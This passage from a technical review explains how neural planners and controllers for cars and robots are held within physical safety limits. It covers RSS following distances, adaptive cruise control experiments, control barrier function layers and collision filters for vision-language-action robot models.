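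The inputs mattered far more. When Brosowsky removed the shape of the lane markings from the input of the hard-constrained network, the share of predicted cut-ins fell to 73.9%, with large differences between runs. In one bend, that network kept its two paths the required distance apart but gave a 77% probability that a car would cut in when the car was only following the road.

The constraint also relies on a correct lane assignment. If the software places the car on the wrong side, the layer pushes the "cut in" path away from the ego vehicle's lane. Because the network outputs positions, a well-separated path can still be undrivable. Limits on separation and drivability would be easy to satisfy together, since the minimum gap corresponds to a lateral acceleration of only 0.16 m/s².

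### Planners that generate trajectories

Many recent planners generate a whole trajectory at once. A diffusion planner starts with random points and removes noise step by step until a path remains. Flow matching learns a velocity field that carries random points towards a path. It needs fewer steps, according to *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026). A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs motion as tokens, the way a language model outputs words. None of these techniques guarantees a drivable path by itself. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) traces many catastrophic failures of generative planners to violations of physical constraints and safety requirements.

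*PC-Diffuser* (2026) adds the vehicle model after the diffusion step. A standard controller follows the generated points and computes an acceleration and a steering angle for each time step, and the bicycle model turns these into a path. The path obeys the bicycle equations whatever points the network produced, but it misses any point that is out of reach. A second stage then adjusts the commands using a control barrier function. This is a function of the vehicle's state that is non-negative in safe states, and it yields a condition on the commands that keeps it non-negative.

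*SAD-Flower* (2025) adds a correction to the learned velocity field as the path is generated, computing it by solving a small optimisation problem. It offers formal guarantees that the finished path avoids unsafe states, stays within the control limits and obeys the equations of motion. *UniConFlow* (2025) also builds equality and inequality constraints into flow matching. Such corrections can enforce only limits that are compatible with one another, so an empty permitted set is a problem here too.

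Limiting only the initial trajectories is a weaker approach. *FIRE-Drive* (2026) starts with trajectories that lie on drivable ground and within the vehicle's reach, then alters them with a diffusion network. This order of steps alone does not ensure that the altered trajectories still meet the limits.

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness and relies on scores to compensate for it. It groups recorded trajectories into typical ones, refines these with a network and predicts how nearby road users would move in response to each candidate. Another network estimates the probability of avoiding each road user at each moment, and the planner multiplies these estimates. The planner also estimates whether nine points on the car's outline and centre stay on drivable ground, then chooses the candidate with the best combined score.

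On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded real traffic, SafeDrive collided in 61 of 12,146 scenes, or 0.5%, and about 1% of its trajectories left the drivable area. Both results were the best among the planners Kim and colleagues compared, though human drivers got the maximum score of 100 on both measures. SafeDrive always picks the best candidate trajectory, even when all of them are bad, and its estimates can be wrong. Digital Trends reports that the team is working with Korean companies to test the system in real vehicles.

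*Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) learns a map of risk around the car and uses it to train its planner, DRiF. DRiF succeeded on 75.9% of the simulated routes in the Bench2Drive benchmark, almost seven percentage points more than the strongest competitor. The risk map is a soft constraint, so DRiF's trajectories "tend to avoid high-risk regions" but are not guaranteed to. *FeaXDrive* (2026) also uses a soft constraint, discouraging sharp curvature during training, as does *Reflect-VLA* (2026), which trains a vision-language-action model with written corrections, for example that a path leaves the drivable area near its sixth point and should move left.

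*Auto-JEPA* (2026) discards every candidate trajectory whose predicted probability of leaving the drivable area exceeds 0.2. If this removes all candidates, the planner restores them and picks the one with the highest score. The threshold is therefore not a hard limit, because the filter has no effect in scenes where every option looks bad. A hard limit would need a different fallback, such as a braking manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance.

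An exact geometric check is a firmer test than a learned probability. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) rejects a candidate trajectory if the ego vehicle's box overlaps the predicted box of another road user. In one scene, the best-scoring candidate overlapped a pedestrian's predicted box by 0.30 m, so the planner chose another with 0.96 m of clearance. This check rules out a collision with the pedestrian's predicted box, but the real pedestrian may walk faster than predicted.

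Engineers can claim only a measured failure rate for a planner that just scores its candidates, and only for conditions like those in the test. SafeDrive's 0.5% is not an estimate for everyday driving, because NAVSIM concentrates on complex scenes. PC-Diffuser supports a much stronger claim about a much narrower property, namely that every path obeys the bicycle equations, even in untested scenes.

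### Feasible, likely and safe

A drivable trajectory may be very unlikely. A car waiting at a red light could keep waiting or accelerate into the junction, and the bicycle layer permits both. Only the learned part of the network makes one prediction more probable than the other. If the learned part is wrong, the planner receives a smooth, physically correct path that the car will not follow. Such an error may be harder to notice than a path with a visible jump.

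A drivable trajectory can still end in a collision. The bicycle equations include the vehicle's position, heading and speed but not other road users, so a path into a parked van can satisfy them. Preventing collisions requires further limits, such as the safe sets for acceleration in the next section.

A real vehicle can also move in ways the equations exclude. The bicycle model assumes that the wheels don't slip sideways, and *Mismatch-Aware Adaptive Constraint Tightening for Bicycle-Model Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that the model departs further from the true motion as speed and curvature grow. If ice limits lateral acceleration to 1 m/s², the tightest radius at 15 m/s is 225 m instead of 56 m, and the car can move only half a metre sideways in the first second. A layer with the dry-road limit still permits the 56 m curve. If the ego vehicle plans such a curve, it will slide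 off the planned path, even though every step of the plan met the layer's limit.

The problem is even clearer with a skidding car, whose direction of travel can differ from its heading by 30 degrees or more. In the bicycle model with equal distances to both axles, that angle is *β*. It cannot exceed 27 degrees even at full steering, and it reaches 20 degrees only in a turn with a radius of about 4 m. A car sliding almost straight ahead at an angle of 20 degrees is therefore outside the permitted set, so a network with this last layer cannot predict its motion correctly.

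Planners can use a model that includes slip. Lee and Kong (2026), in *Sideslip-Conditioned Drift Trajectory Planning with Flow Matching and Control Barrier Functions*, generate paths for a car that drifts on purpose, with requested angles of 20 to 45 degrees between heading and direction of travel. A correction based on a control barrier function then makes the path satisfy limits on the road edges, tyre friction and actuators. They tested the planner in a racing simulator over 30 laps for each of six angles. The correction applies only at the planned points, and its friction limit comes from a model of the tyres. On a public road, the system would first have to estimate the grip, and it may not detect black ice until the car begins to slide.

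## How is a car's acceleration command kept within a safe interval?

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an open road and a set distance when another car is ahead. While it follows a car, its only output is the acceleration it requests from the engine and brakes, so the permitted set is an interval. In 2021, Brosowsky and colleagues trained a neural network for this task and used the softmax layer described earlier to keep its command between two limits. In his thesis, Brosowsky derived a stricter upper limit from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and ran a new experiment. Whether keeping the command within the limits prevents a crash depends on how the software computes them.

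### The minimum distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance systems. One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. The others concern reckless cut-ins, right of way, poor visibility and evasive manoeuvres. RSS turns these rules into conditions with adjustable parameters. For car following, the condition is a minimum gap that lets the rear car stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

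Suppose the front car brakes at *b_f* from speed *v_f* until it stops. The ego vehicle, travelling at *v*, needs a response time *ρ* before its brakes take hold, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a_max* throughout that time. It then brakes at *b_ego*. The two stopping distances are

$$s_{ego} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a_{max}\rho)^2}{2\,b_{ego}}, \qquad s_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_f}$$

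and the minimum distance is the difference between them, or zero if the difference is negative:

$$d_{min} = \max(0,\; s_{ego} - s_f)$$

Brosowsky assumed that the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s and then brakes at 7 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the ego vehicle covers 12.9 m during the response time, reaches 26.5 m/s, and needs another 50.2 m to stop, for a total of 63.0 m. The front car stops after 39.1 m, so the minimum distance between them is about 24.0 m.

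The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it could miss an earlier collision. Brosowsky proves that it can't miss one as long as the front car is assumed to brake harder than the ego vehicle, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. If engineers instead assumed that the front car brakes at only 5 m/s², the formula would give a minimum distance of 0.5 m. But the gap would shrink by 5 m before the ego vehicle had slowed to the front car's speed, so the cars would collide.

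The original paper's derivation also had a small error, which an engineer at a car-parts company noticed. Braun (2018) published a corrected version in *Minimum safe distance*.

### From a distance to an interval

In its basic form, RSS makes the car brake as soon as the gap falls below the minimum and keep braking until the gap is large enough again or the car has stopped, according to Mobileye's web page *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. With Brosowsky's numbers, a car could be accelerating at a gap of 24.1 m and have to brake at 7 m/s² at 23.9 m.

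Brosowsky therefore lowers the upper limit gradually as the gap approaches the minimum. The calculation again assumes that the front car brakes fully and that the ego vehicle accelerates at 3 m/s² during the response time. After that, the ego vehicle's acceleration falls from a starting value by 6 m/s² every second until the vehicle is braking at 7 m/s². The upper limit is the highest starting value that still avoids a collision. A larger gap leaves more time for braking to build up, so the limit is higher. At the minimum distance there is no time left, and the limit is −7 m/s².

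The lower limit comes from ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. It allows braking at up to 5 m/s² at speeds below 5 m/s and up to 3.5 m/s² above 20 m/s, with a gradual transition between those speeds. This cap also limits the harm if the system brakes for a car that isn't there.

With both cars at 25 m/s, Brosowsky's equations give the following limits.

| Gap | Upper limit | Lower limit | Permitted command |
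|---|---|---|---|
| 56 m or more | 3.0 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² | Anything between the limits |
| 50 m | 2.1 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² | Anything between the limits |
| 40 m | 0.2 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² | Anything between the limits |
| 30 m | −2.6 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² | Anything between the limits |
| 27.7 m | −3.5 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | −5.2 m/s² | Overridden | −5.2 m/s² |
| 24.0 m or less | −7.0 m/s² | Overridden | −7.0 m/s² |

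The controller targets a two-second time gap, which is 50 m at this speed. In steady traffic the safe interval is therefore wide, and its limits rarely affect the network's command.

Below 27.7 m, the upper limit drops below the lower one, so no command is permitted. For this case Brosowsky defines an emergency mode, in which the upper limit replaces the lower one. The interval then contains a single value, so the network no longer influences the command. Relaxing the lower limit, which comes from the standard, makes sense because the upper limit is the one that prevents the collision.

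### Leaving a safe command for the next step

The controller issues a new command every tenth of a second, and each command must leave the car able to avoid a collision after that tenth as well as during it. Suppose a car travels at 25 m/s and a stationary obstacle is 10 m ahead. The car will move about 2.5 m in the next tenth of a second whatever the command, so a limit that covers only that step would permit every command, including full acceleration. But the car needs about 45 m to stop even if it brakes at 7 m/s² immediately, so a crash is already unavoidable. Within half a second, the limit will permit no command at all.

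A safe set must therefore exclude commands that lead to a state without a safe command. RSS does this by keeping one manoeuvre, full braking, always available. As long as the gap is at least the minimum distance, the car can accelerate at any rate up to the assumed maximum for half a second and still stop in time. If the gap then falls below the minimum, the controller requests full braking, and the minimum distance already includes the room needed to stop. The proof depends only on the cap of 3 m/s² and on full braking below the minimum distance, while the gradual limit between them makes the ride smoother.

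*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks this reasoning with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. It proves that cars following the RSS rule for driving in line do not collide. The model doesn't specify which permitted command a controller chooses, so the proof holds for any choice among them. The controller can therefore be a neural network with a constraint layer. The paper also translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, and uses monitors to measure how well a simulation agrees with the model.

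Brosowsky's proof assumes that the car brakes at 7 m/s² half a second after the request, but the brakes in his simulator respond with a lag. With a time constant of 0.3 s, they complete only about 81% of a requested change in half a second. The guarantee still holds because the formula assumes that the car accelerates during the whole response time, while the simulated car begins to slow down earlier. A car whose braking started only after half a second and then built up slowly would not have this margin.

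### Two experiments in a simulator

Brosowsky and colleagues trained their networks by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the networks for keeping the two-second gap and penalized strong accelerations and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In the simulations, the front car drove at constant or varying speed, moved in stop-and-go traffic, or changed lanes. Other cars also cut in.

For the 2021 paper, the team compared three variants: a network with the limits built in, a network with no limits, and an unconstrained network whose output was clipped to the same interval in a separate step. They trained each type of network six times, for a million steps each time, which is almost 28 hours of simulated driving. After each training run, they tested the network in 100 episodes of up to five minutes.

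| Network | Crash rate | Smallest gap | Discomfort | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit built in | 0.0% | 0.88 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 0.7% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| Output clipped | 0.0% | 0.85 | 1.52 | 4.8 |

The third column shows the smallest time gap in an episode as a fraction of two seconds. Discomfort combines the squared acceleration and the squared jerk. Tracking error is the average squared deviation from the two-second gap, so an error of 4.8 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 2.2 s. The clipped network's smallest time gap per episode averaged at least 1.7 s, so its large error must come mainly from falling too far behind.

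Clipping prevented crashes as well as the built-in limit did, but the built-in limit produced better driving, with less than a quarter of the tracking error and less than half the discomfort. The unconstrained network crashed in 0.7% of 600 episodes, which is about four crashes, so the difference from zero could be due to chance. During training, it crashed far more often.

The limits in this experiment were also weaker than the ones derived above. Brosowsky and colleagues extrapolated the front car's motion instead of assuming that it could brake fully at any moment. If the front car is cruising steadily, the extrapolation doesn't account for sudden hard braking, and the limit tightens only after the system measures the braking. The 24.0 m figure therefore doesn't apply to these results.

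The experiment in the thesis did use the RSS worst case. It also added a network with clipping as its last layer, so the clipping affected the training gradients. The time gap error here is the average deviation in seconds, without squaring, so the values can't be compared directly with those in the previous table.

| Network | Crash rate | Time gap error | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit built in | 0% | 0.52 s | 0.08 m/s³ |
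| Clipping as a separate step | 0% | 0.52 s | 0.09 m/s³ |
| Clipping as the last layer | 0% | 0.82 s | 0.08 m/s³ |
| No limit | 7% | 1.29 s | 0.07 m/s³ |

This time, clipping as a separate step did as well as the built-in limit. One possible reason is that all networks in the thesis received the two limits as inputs, whereas the 2021 paper describes this only for the network with the built-in limit. Without these inputs, a network has to infer from the traffic where its output will be clipped. The new limits and changes to the reward may also have contributed.

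The remaining advantage of the built-in limit was in training, where the network that used it learned fastest and most steadily. Clipping as the last layer did worse in the final test, which would fit the lost gradients described earlier, but its error varied by 0.49 s between training runs. A separate clip therefore seems a reasonable choice for a controller with one output, and it is also easier to add to an existing network.

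The thesis also shows how little the guarantee depends on the network's quality. When Brosowsky reduced each layer from 256 neurons to 64, the car followed badly, with the time gap error rising to 2.16 s, but the crash rate stayed at zero.

Rewards alone did not eliminate crashes. The unconstrained network's crash rate fell from over 60% early in training to roughly 10% at the end. When Brosowsky removed the reward penalties for discomfort, the rate fell to almost zero. A hard limit on the acceleration command let him include comfort in the reward without reducing protection against crashes.

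Brosowsky tested the controller only in simulation, where it had no crashes. The proof predicts this result because the simulator satisfied the proof's assumptions, so the result mainly confirms that the software implements the limits correctly. The experiments can't show how often real traffic violates those assumptions.

### When another car cuts in

The proof assumes the initial gap is at least the minimum distance. A car that changes lanes can create a smaller gap before the ego vehicle has time to respond. In the thesis, Brosowsky avoided this case by letting new cars appear only beyond the minimum distance.

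Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s when the other car cuts in 12 m ahead of the ego vehicle, half the minimum distance. If the other car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle can fall back. If the other car immediately brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle responds as the formula assumes, they collide at a relative speed of about 7 m/s. The emergency mode still supplies a command after the cut-in, but no command can guarantee safety.

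RSS deals with this by assigning responsibility for the accident to the driver who cut in too closely, and not to the ego vehicle, because that driver broke a rule. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) agrees that no car can guarantee absolute safety through its own behaviour, and that trying to avoid every collision others could cause is neither meaningful nor possible. Responsibility is a sensible basis for a rule, but passengers also want to avoid crashes that are someone else's fault. RSS therefore also requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, for example by swerving into a free lane.

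The Safety Force Field, a related model from 2019 that Brosowsky compares with RSS, permits any manoeuvre that is at least as good as braking. If a car approaches from the side, moving over is often better than braking in a straight line, but an acceleration limit can't express that option. The model's inventors worked out the calculations only for a simplified example.

Close but harmless cut-ins are also a problem. If a car cuts in 20 m ahead at the same speed of 25 m/s, the gap is below the minimum and the controller commands braking at 7 m/s². The braking is brief, because 20 m is sufficient once the following car has slowed by about 1 m/s. Brosowsky's gradual limit doesn't prevent this, since the gap jumps past the range in which the limit tightens smoothly. A driver close behind may not expect such sudden braking.

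Predicting the cut-in helps with both problems. The prediction network described in the previous section gave about 2.7 s of warning. If the ego vehicle brakes gently at 1 m/s² for that long, its speed drops from 25 to 22.3 m/s. The minimum distance to a car that moves in at 25 m/s then falls from 24.0 m to 12.9 m. The prediction is not guaranteed, but a wrong one only slows the car a little.

### Choosing the worst case

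Every number in the formula is an assumption about what can happen on the road. The table shows how changing one of these numbers affects the minimum distance when both cars travel at 25 m/s.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Values in the thesis | 24.0 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 18.1 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 31.8 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 43.4 m |
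| Ego vehicle brakes at only 5 m/s² | 44.0 m |
| Front car stops instantly, as in a collision | 63.0 m |

If engineers assume the ego vehicle can brake at 7 m/s² but it can brake at only 5 m/s², perhaps because its tyres are worn and the road is wet, a gap of 24.0 m is too short. In the worst case, it hits the car ahead at a relative speed of about 13 m/s.

More cautious values require larger gaps between cars, which reduces how much traffic a lane can carry. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 25 m/s, a lane can carry about 3,100 cars an hour with gaps of 24.0 m and about 1,300 with gaps of 63.0 m. Larger gaps also give other drivers more room to cut in. Brosowsky points out that the safest policy would be not to move at all, and describes his values as a compromise between safety and practical distances.

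The two-second rule taught to human drivers requires 50 m at this speed, more than twice the distance in the thesis. But the rule doesn't depend on the speed of the car ahead. If that car is travelling at only 10 m/s, Brosowsky's formula requires 56.8 m, so a two-second gap would be too short.

Mobileye argues that the assumptions should be reasonable rather than extreme. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to assist human drivers, warns that overly defensive driving would block traffic and limit how widely such systems could be used. It replaces RSS's original braking pattern with one intended for preventive braking. The formal guarantee still depends on every road user following the rules.

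What counts as reasonable is partly a social question. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) observes that where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. A theorem prover can verify the safe distance for an assumed braking rate of 8 m/s², but people have to decide whether to plan for the rare car that brakes at 10 m/s². They must weigh the risk to the people in the car against the delay to everyone else, so there is a good case for regulators to make this decision, or at least to require manufacturers to publish the values they assume.

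Data can inform the choice of car-following values. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, lists a study that calibrated them on recordings of everyday driving. Such recordings show which gaps drivers normally keep, but they are less useful for the worst case because they rarely include emergency braking. Many people also follow too closely, and values calibrated to match their driving would carry the same risks.

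A presentation published by NIST, the US standards institute, proposes RSS as a benchmark that regulators could use for any make of automated car, and announces an open-source software library. The library implements only part of the RSS model, but covers following, oncoming traffic, lane changes and intersections. Manufacturers that use the shared code can avoid deriving the formula again and repeating old mistakes, though two cars that run it with different braking values will still keep different distances.

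## How are limits enforced on robots and on networks that act from camera images?

A car that follows another has one command to limit and one vehicle to track, whereas a robot arm usually has six or seven joints, often works close to people, and has to touch some objects while avoiding others. Its controller must keep joint angles, joint speeds, motor torques, contact force and distance to people within limits.

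### Fixed boxes and limits that depend on the scene

Each motor has a fixed range of allowed torques and speeds, whatever is in front of the robot, so one scaled sigmoid per joint can enforce either limit. This works only if the network outputs the limited quantity itself. If a network commands speeds but the limit is on position, the allowed speeds depend on where the joint is. For example, if a joint is 5 degrees from its end stop and holds each command for a twentieth of a second, any speed above 100 degrees per second toward the stop drives it into the stop. The allowed speed range has to shrink as the joint nears the stop, but the robot can calculate it from its joint sensors.

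Distance and force limits depend on the scene. Before contact, the only way to limit the force is to limit the speed. If the moving part of an arm has a mass *m* and hits a hand resting on a table, and the hand yields like a spring of stiffness *k*, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{m k}$$

With an illustrative mass of 4 kg and stiffness of 25,000 N/m, the arm must move at no more than 0.44 m/s to keep the force below 140 N. Limiting each joint's speed to a separate interval doesn't ensure this. A shoulder joint turning at 1 radian per second moves the gripper at 0.4 m/s when the gripper is 0.4 m away, and at 0.8 m/s when the arm is stretched to 0.8 m. The limit on joint speeds therefore depends on the arm's pose and on whether a person is within reach.

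### From a wall to a linear limit

A control barrier function turns a limit on where the robot may be into a limit on its next command. Take a mobile robot that drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.2 m away. Let *d* be its distance from the wall, *h* = *d* − 0.2 the distance it has left, and *u* the commanded speed towards the wall. The barrier condition says that *h* may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to *h* itself:

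$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h, \qquad \text{which here means} \qquad u \le \alpha\,(d - 0.2)$$

With α = 2 per second, the robot may drive at up to 2 m/s when it is 1.2 m from the wall, 1 m/s at 0.7 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.3 m. The limit is zero at 0.2 m, so the robot can keep approaching that line but never crosses it.

Real controllers hold each command until the next one. At 20 commands a second and α = 2, the robot covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance between commands. At α = 30, it could cover one and a half times the remaining distance and cross the line before the next command. To prevent this, α times the time between commands must not exceed 1.

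The same idea works around obstacles. For a robot at position *p* and a round obstacle with centre *c* and radius *r*,

$$h = \lVert p - c\rVert^2 - r^2, \qquad 2\,(p-c)\cdot u \ge -\alpha h$$

where *u* is now a velocity with a direction. The permitted positions form a region with a hole in it, which most constraint layers cannot handle. But at any given position, the permitted commands are simply those on one side of a straight line. This is a single linear limit, and the closed-form projection described earlier enforces it.

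If the network commands an acceleration *a*, the derivative of *h* contains only the speed *v*, so the condition has to be applied twice. Xiao, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *BarrierNet*, give the general form. For the wall it becomes

$$a \le p_1 p_2\, h - (p_1 + p_2)\, v$$

with two positive gains, *p₁* and *p₂*. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s with half a metre left. With both gains at 2, it must brake at 2 m/s², although 1 m/s² would be enough to stop in time. With both gains at 5, it may still accelerate at 2.5 m/s².

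High gains, though, can require more braking than the motors can deliver. At 2 m/s with 0.4 m left, gains of 5 require braking at 10 m/s². If the motors can manage only 5 m/s², no command satisfies both the braking requirement and the motors' limit, even though full braking would stop the robot in exactly 0.4 m.

### BarrierNet and driving from camera images

In BarrierNet, the network computes the gains from its observations, so the robot can keep a wide distance in one situation and pass close to an obstacle in another. The last layer solves a small optimisation problem to find a command that meets the barrier conditions, and training adjusts the gains by passing gradients through the solver. Xiao and colleagues call the adjusted conditions "soft", but the layer still enforces them as hard constraints on the command.

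*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts this layer at the end of a network that drives from a single front camera. The network uses the images to estimate the car's speed, steering angle, heading error and position in the lane, and an obstacle's position. From these estimates, the layer computes an acceleration and a steering rate that keep the car in its lane and outside a disk around the obstacle. The team used VISTA, a simulator that generates new views from real recordings, to turn about two hours of recorded driving into around 400,000 training images. A conventional controller with access to the true positions supplied the correct commands for training.

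In the simulator, the car crashed into the obstacle in 53% of runs without the barrier layer and in 28% with it. When the layer received the true obstacle positions instead of the network's estimates, the crash rate fell to 3%. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the 28% to wrong estimates and suggest that the remaining 3% may come from an imperfect vehicle model and from motion between commands. Errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most harmful because they can place it on the wrong side of the car. The paper's claim that "the safety is guaranteed" therefore holds only for the obstacle as the network estimates it.

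The team also drove a full-size Lexus on a snowy test site. For safety, they mostly inserted virtual obstacles into the camera images and used a real parked car in only a few tests. In the examples shown, the car left more room around obstacles with the barrier layer and stayed on the road in sharp bends. The paper reports no crash rates for the real car, so the drives show that the system runs on a vehicle but not how reliable it is.

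### A learned way out

A car following another can always brake fully as a fallback, but a drone in the middle of a flip has no fallback that simple. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train a fallback manoeuvre instead, using a method they call PS2-RL.

One method first trains a backup controller whose only task is to bring the robot quickly and safely into a small region, such as states close to hovering, where a conventional controller provably keeps it safe. At every decision, the software simulates this backup from the current state. A constraint layer, called a control-invariant layer, then permits only commands that keep the backup available. The backup's own command is always among them, so the permitted set is never empty. The learned backup needs no proof, because the simulation checks whether it works from the current state, and a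 poor backup only restricts the robot more.

The second training phase teaches the task by reinforcement learning with the layer in place. Yun and colleagues used two tasks where following the target path exactly would break the limit. A simulated vehicle has to follow a wave that swings 2.5 m to each side in a lane that ends at 1.8 m. A simulated drone has to fly a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 m under a 3 m ceiling. The table covers 10,000 test episodes per method and task, and an episode counts as safe only if the robot never breaks a limit.

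| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error | Loop: safe episodes | Loop: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Self-adjusting penalty (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Conventional barrier function (CBF-RL) | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
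| Switch to a recovery controller (MPS) | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

With the high penalty, the drone never broke the lane limit and exceeded the ceiling by at most 4 mm. But its error was about twice that of PS2-RL, and a penalty doesn't guarantee that the limits will hold. From states close to the ceiling, the learned backup recovered the drone in 69% of cases, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one, which explains why the drone could follow the loop more closely.

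A decision takes 0.34 ms for the vehicle and 0.62 ms for the drone. Training on the task took 4.4 hours for the vehicle and 12.8 hours for the drone on one graphics processor. The guarantee holds only if the equations of motion are known exactly. Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on hardware or with cameras.

### When limits conflict

If a robot commands its velocity directly and all obstacles stand still, it can always satisfy every barrier condition by stopping. Limits start to conflict when the robot has momentum, when obstacles move, or when noise puts the robot past a limit, and the solver then finds no permitted command. Some layers give the solver slack, which lets it break a limit for a penalty, but the penalty determines which limit it breaks.

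In *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026), engineers rank the limits instead. The layer applies a closed-form projection for each limit in turn, with the most important last so that no later projection can undo it. Suppose a lane limit caps a car's sideways speed at 0.2 m/s, but the car needs 0.6 m/s to clear an obstacle. If the lane projection comes first and the obstacle projection second, the command is 0.6 m/s and the car leaves its lane. In the opposite order, the command is 0.2 m/s and the car hits the obstacle.

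When limits have no natural ranking, such as those for three equally solid obstacles, PoSafeNet computes commands for several orders and either picks one command or averages them. Wong and colleagues compared PoSafeNet with BarrierNet and other layers on a wheeled robot among three obstacles, a two-joint arm, and camera-based driving in VISTA.

| Measure | BarrierNet | BarrierNet with slack | PoSafeNet, one order | PoSafeNet, average |
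|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot: runs in which the layer always found a command | 44% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Wheeled robot: time per run | 7.1 s | 7.5 s | 0.28 s | 1.5 s |
| Arm: smallest obstacle margin (negative means a violation) | −9.6 | −4.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Arm: time per run | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 0.10 s | 0.17 s |
| Driving: runs without a collision | 0% | Not tested | 100% | 100% |
| Driving: time outside the lane | 0% | Not tested | 37% | 20% |

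The driving result is less impressive than it looks, because BarrierNet also avoided every collision when Wong and colleagues removed its lane limit. It then spent 29% of the time outside the lane, which is between the figures for the two versions of PoSafeNet. Wong and colleagues also say that PoSafeNet's guarantee doesn't cover the driving task, because the task's limits may not meet the geometric conditions of the proof.

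Those conditions matter even for two simple limits. Suppose the lower-ranked limit is u₁ ≤ 0, the higher-ranked limit is u₁ + u₂ ≥ 2, and the raw command is (1, 0). Projecting the command onto the lower-ranked limit gives (0, 0), and projecting that result onto the higher-ranked limit gives (1, 1), which breaks the lower-ranked limit. A solver would have found (0, 2), which satisfies both. PoSafeNet therefore gains speed but risks breaking a limit unnecessarily, although the paper says it breaks lower-ranked limits only when it has to.

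Choosing which limit takes priority is a safety decision. Wong and colleagues rank the arm's joint limits above obstacle avoidance, so the gripper may enter a forbidden area to protect a joint. That is reasonable if the obstacle is a box, but not if it is a person.

### Robot foundation models

Vision-language-action models control robots that follow written instructions. Engineers usually leave the model unchanged, because retraining it is expensive, and add the limits afterwards. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with AEGIS, a barrier layer placed after the robot model π0.5. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction and names the one object most likely to be in the way. The software locates that object from depth measurements and encloses it and the gripper in separate ellipsoids, which the barrier layer keeps apart.

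Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. The layer raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% of 1,600 to 68.9%, and took 0.36 ms per step. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, because a robot that knocks things over often blocks its own way to the target, but in the suite with the longest tasks it fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. They also tried AEGIS on a real arm with two tasks, but describe only example runs.

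They prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if perception identifies and encloses it correctly. Almost a third of the episodes still ended with a collision. They attribute these collisions to wrongly identified or located obstacles and to the rest of the arm, which the layer doesn't protect. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) addresses several links of the arm together.

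AEGIS identifies the obstacle once, at the start, so it cannot follow one that moves. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) update the obstacles at every step with a filter called KNOWS. They found that one small part of π0.5's internal attention reliably marks the object the robot is about to approach, and KNOWS treats everything else as an obstacle. The table shows their results with moving obstacles, where "safe success" means the robot finished the task without a collision. The fixed filter imitates AEGIS and uses only the obstacle's starting position.

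| Task suite | Success, no filter | Success, KNOWS | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, fixed filter | Safe success, KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.5% | 66.5% | 14.5% | 34.0% | 54.5% |
| Object | 48.5% | 78.5% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 70.5% |
| Goal | 79.0% | 86.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% | 63.5% |
| Long | 63.5% | 45.5% | 18.0% | 18.5% | 34.5% |

KNOWS lowered task success by about 20 percentage points in two suites and raised it in the other two. Safe success improved in all four, and it is the fairer measure because a robot that knocks a glass off the table while finishing its task has not succeeded. The robot still collided in 14% to 34% of episodes, depending on the suite. The filter takes 49 ms per step on average and the control loop allows 50 ms, so a slightly slower computer could not keep up.

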